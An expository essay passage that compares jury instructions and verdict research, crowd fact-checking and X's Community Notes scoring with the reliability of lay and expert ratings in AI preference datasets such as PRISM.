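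Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries differ from judges mainly in needing stronger evidence to convict. In an older study that they cite, 106 judges and 25 jurors expressed "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a percentage. The judges' answers averaged 89 percent and the jurors' 79 percent, which suggests instead that jurors should convict more easily. The jurors gave almost the same figure, 77 percent, for the weaker standard used in civil cases. People may apply a phrase differently from how they translate it into a percentage, so replacing "reasonable doubt" with a number could change verdicts in unintended ways.

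Some of the disagreement between judges and juries was about values. According to an encyclopedia article, *Jury*, Kalven and Zeisel attributed 34 percent of disagreements to the facts alone, 21 percent to values alone and 45 percent to both. For example, a jury might have a broader idea of self-defence than the law does. Kalven and Zeisel thought that close evidence "liberated" jurors to follow their values. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) returned to this idea with newer data. Kalven and Zeisel relied on judges to explain what the juries had been thinking, so the percentages are uncertain. But if they are roughly right, most disagreements weren't purely factual mistakes by one side.

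### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Randall (2019) quotes a typical instruction that American judges give jurors before they decide a case: "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." California replaced it in 2003 with "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember", according to *Tackling Legalese* (2014). The new version means nearly the same thing. It drops "innocent", which indicated that a witness who gets something wrong may not be lying, but "mistakes" implies much the same.

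Veda and Robert Charrow ran the classic test of such rewriting in 1979. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* describes how they rewrote 14 instructions for civil trials, removing technical words, multiple negatives and clauses embedded in other clauses. They tested the new versions on 48 people who had come to court for jury service but hadn't sat on a trial. Comprehension improved by 35 to 41 percent, depending on how they measured it. But participants heard short instructions one at a time, with no trial to apply them to.

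Elwork and colleagues made the task more realistic by showing 314 mock jurors videotaped criminal trials. One was an attempted murder case with several alternative charges and an insanity plea. With the original instructions, jurors answered 51 percent of questions about the law correctly. A first rewrite of the instructions raised the figure to 66 percent, and a second raised it to 80 percent. The second rewrite helped almost as much as the first, so a rewrite that fails may only have needed further revision.

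Other results were more mixed. Severance and Loftus found that clearer instructions helped 216 students apply the law to new cases, but didn't significantly improve their scores on a multiple-choice test. In *Improving the ability of jurors to comprehend and apply criminal jury instructions* (1982), they blamed misunderstandings on grammar and presentation as well as unfamiliar legal terms. When they repeated the experiment with 306 members of the public, only the instruction about previous convictions produced a significant improvement. In two experiments by another team, a "simplified" instruction about the death penalty didn't help, but it was a single 52-word sentence.

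All of these plain-language results come from mock jurors, because a court can't easily give different juries different versions of the law. According to the Scottish Government review, almost all the studies are American, and American instructions tend to be longer and more complicated than Scottish ones.

Even clear instructions don't help if people don't notice them. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions. When the jurors summarised the judge's instructions in their own words, only 6.5 percent mentioned the warning. A quarter said they didn't remember it even when asked about it directly.

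### Written copies and lists of questions

Courts can also give jurors a written copy of the judge's instructions without rewording them. Cheryl Thomas tested this in 2010 with 243 people who had come to court in Winchester for jury service. They watched an hour-long mock trial and discussed it in groups of nine to twelve. Among those who only heard the instructions, 31 percent could identify both questions that the law of self-defence required them to answer, compared with 48 percent of those who also received a written copy. The Independent reported that a fifth of the jurors without a written copy identified neither question.

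Results from real trials are less consistent. In Wisconsin, judges agreed to choose at random which of 67 trials would have written instructions, and jurors who had them understood the law no better than jurors who didn't. But many jurors answered the researchers' questions at home, on average two days later and without the written copy. In Michigan, 600 jurors from criminal trials received their questionnaires straight after the trial, and those with written instructions did better.

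Written instructions may also help jurors correct one another. Researchers in Arizona recorded 50 real juries discussing civil cases, all with written instructions, and 79 percent of what the jurors said about the law was accurate. Other jurors corrected about half of the mistakes. In an earlier study of mock juries without written instructions, about half of the statements about the law were wrong, and other jurors corrected only 12 percent of them. The two studies differed in their cases and methods, so written instructions probably account for only part of the gap.

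A more ambitious approach, known as a route to verdict or a question trail, turns the law into a list of questions. In a self-defence case, jurors might be asked whether the defendant believed he was under attack and, if so, whether he used reasonable force. Spivak, Ogloff and Clough (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, describe it as a series of written factual questions, in logical order, with the legal concepts built in. According to Counsel's *How the jury system really works*, juries now always get written directions, which usually include yes-or-no questions.

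This is decomposition. Because the law defines guilt by its parts, there is less doubt about which questions to ask and how to combine the answers than there is with most rubrics that developers write for AI responses.

In an Australian experiment with 183 mock jurors, a written summary of the judge's directions improved answers to simple questions about the law, but not to harder ones that required people to apply it. A route to verdict, which is a list of questions for jurors to work through, improved answers to the harder questions but not the simple ones. The participants gave only true-or-false answers and didn't discuss the case, so it is unclear how large the benefit would be in a real jury room.

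Several other experiments found little or no benefit. McKay, Nolan and Smithson tested 92 mock jurors in *Effectiveness of Question Trails as Jury Decision Aids* and found only limited evidence that question trails helped. The Scottish Government review reports that the trails helped with a case of aggravated robbery but not with cases of kidnapping or indecent assault. In a study of 545 mock jurors, recordings showed that few of the juries had used their list of questions. When 665 people judged a mock murder case with a possible death sentence, a route to verdict improved their understanding, but rewriting the instructions in plain language improved it more. The route to verdict didn't explain what a "mitigating factor" was, so people still had to answer a question they didn't understand.

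People also dispute whether these lists change the jury's job. Comiskey (2016), in *Tempest in a Teapot*, asks whether they interfere with a jury's right to deliberate freely. Juries sometimes acquit because they consider a law unjust, and a list of factual questions leaves no obvious place for this. People will see such a list as a clarification if they think juries should only apply the law, and as a substitute question if they think juries should also temper it.

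In an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, people reported more violations when they judged the parts of a rule than when they judged the rule directly, so question lists might also lead to more convictions. Courts could test this by comparing verdicts with and without the lists, although a change in the conviction rate wouldn't show which verdicts were right.

### Laypeople who check the news

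*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared laypeople with professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professionals researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online read only the headlines and opening sentences.

Laypeople and fact-checkers rated how far each article described an event that actually happened, and how true, accurate, reliable, trustworthy, objective and unbiased it was. The researchers averaged the seven ratings into one score. The average score from a group of about 10 to 15 laypeople, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, matched the fact-checkers' scores about as well as the fact-checkers' scores matched one another.

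That standard is lower than it sounds, because the fact-checkers often disagreed. The correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was about 0.62 on average, and all three put an article in the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", only about half the time. The seven questions also mix facts with something closer to values, since an accurate article can still be biased. The crowd therefore predicted the fact-checkers' scores as well as another fact-checker would have, but this doesn't show that the crowd or the fact-checkers were right.

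The laypeople were also doing a different task, because they did no research and could judge only whether a story sounded true. For these articles, sounding true was a good guide to being true. It might become a worse guide if publishers learned to write false stories that sound plausible.

Another experiment, *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), was less encouraging. Ordinary people and professionals evaluated 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple votes nor more sophisticated ways of combining the public's answers identified false stories as well as the professionals did. The crowd did best when the researchers counted only people who knew a lot about politics. New stories may be harder to judge because there is less to compare them with, but the two studies also used different articles, questions and raters.

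Political differences remain even when a crowd does well on average. Allen and colleagues found that people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more. Democrats may have been better at judging these articles, or the fact-checkers may have shared more of the Democrats' assumptions, and we can't tell which from agreement alone.

### Notes that need support from both sides

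Community Notes, a system on the social network X, deals with political disagreement by building it into the scoring. Users write notes to correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core of the scoring rule is roughly

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

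A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The software estimates every term from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. If two groups regularly rate the same notes in opposite ways, it places those groups at opposite ends of the viewpoint scale. A note usually needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to appear.

As an invented example, suppose the overall average is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and each rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1.

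| | Helpful, according to the −1 group | Helpful, according to the +1 group | Slant | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | −0.4 | 0.10 |
| Note B | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0.45 |

X would show note B but not note A. If 700 people from the first group and 100 from the second rated note A, 80 percent of its ratings would be "helpful", but its score would still be 0.10 because the software attributes the extra support to slant. The real system also moves scores closer to zero when a note has few ratings.

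In 2025, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported that more than 90 percent of the notes written since 2021 never appeared. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, examined 1.9 million notes and compared the software's viewpoint scale with political data from 13 countries. They found that the scale matched the main political divide in each country, and concluded that the system fails "by design" on the most divisive posts because notes on these posts rarely win support from both sides.

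So an unresolved note isn't necessarily one that people judged badly. Everyone in one group might have judged note A correctly, and everyone in the other wrongly. A note may also remain unresolved because few people rated it, or because raters, who are asked whether it is helpful rather than whether it is accurate, thought it was true but unnecessary.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has been in a court dispute with X, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which users had written accurate notes. On 209 of them, X had not shown an accurate note to all users. The group chose the posts itself, so the share may not be typical, but these cases show that users can fail to agree on accurate notes.

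Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) had medical experts check 205 published notes on the subject, and about 97 percent were entirely accurate. So people with different viewpoints can agree on notes even about a politically contested subject. But the study covered only notes that had passed the test, so it can't show how many accurate notes about vaccines did not pass.

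### Comparing topics in AI preference data

Developers would like to know which topics produce reliable preferences about AI answers. PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, seems a good place to look. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants held some conversations on any topic they chose, some about their values and some about controversial subjects.

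PRISM can't show how far people agree about each topic. Participants wrote their own questions and rated the answers to them, so two people rarely rated the same answer. Different groups also chose different topics. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to talk about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, for example, and people over 55 were more likely than young adults to talk about elections. Unusual ratings of answers about elections could therefore be due to the topic or to the age of the people who chose it.

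Datasets in which several people compare the same answers are more useful for this purpose. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in two such datasets by cause. Most came from questions that left too much open or from differences in the style of the answers, such as length. If someone asks for a poem without saying what kind, one rater may prefer a funny one and another a sad one. Rewording the request to specify the kind could settle this, but it would also make the request less like those people really send. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models couldn't distinguish preferences shared by all raters from those held by a narrow majority.

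Comparing rates of agreement between topics can still be misleading. Suppose that any two raters agree 90 percent of the time when one answer is clearly better, and 60 percent of the time when the answers are close, whatever the subject. Their agreement on a topic is then

90% × share of clear pairs + 60% × share of close pairs

Suppose raters agree 90 percent of the time when one answer in a pair is clearly better and 60 percent of the time when neither is, whether the topic is programming or politics. If two thirds of the programming pairs are clear, raters will agree on programming 80 percent of the time. If one sixth of the politics pairs are clear, they will agree on politics 65 percent of the time. Politics would look harder to judge, but only because of which answers the developer paired. The same thing happens with juries when one city settles its easy cases before trial and another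 doesn't.

### Lay and expert raters

On technical topics, people who largely agree can be making the same mistake. Shekar and colleagues showed medical answers written by doctors or by an AI system to 300 laypeople (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024). Physicians had already sorted the AI's answers by accuracy. The participants found even the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice.

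Preferring an AI system's answer isn't always a mistake. Schneiders and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, found that laypeople were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers when they didn't know which was which. Their willingness to act on advice doesn't show whether it was good, and the model's advice may have been as sound as the lawyers'. Before counting these choices as errors, one would need lawyers to judge the same advice without knowing its source.

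Experts aren't a perfect standard. Fact-checkers often disagreed with one another about the same articles, and judges may convict more readily than juries because they have a different idea of reasonable doubt. Comparing laypeople with a single expert would count every such difference as a lay mistake. A more informative test would have several experts and several laypeople judge the same items independently, then check whether the laypeople disagree with the experts more than the experts disagree with one another.

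A similar design could separate the difficulty of a topic from the other explanations. Developers would assign raters to topics at random and give each topic the same mix of clear and close pairs, using experts or later events to decide which pairs were clear. They could then reword a random half of the questions. Community Alignment, a preference dataset that Meta researchers published in 2025, partly achieves this. Many people in five countries compared the same answers, so their disagreements can't be due to different answers. But for most of the questions, nobody has established which answer was right.
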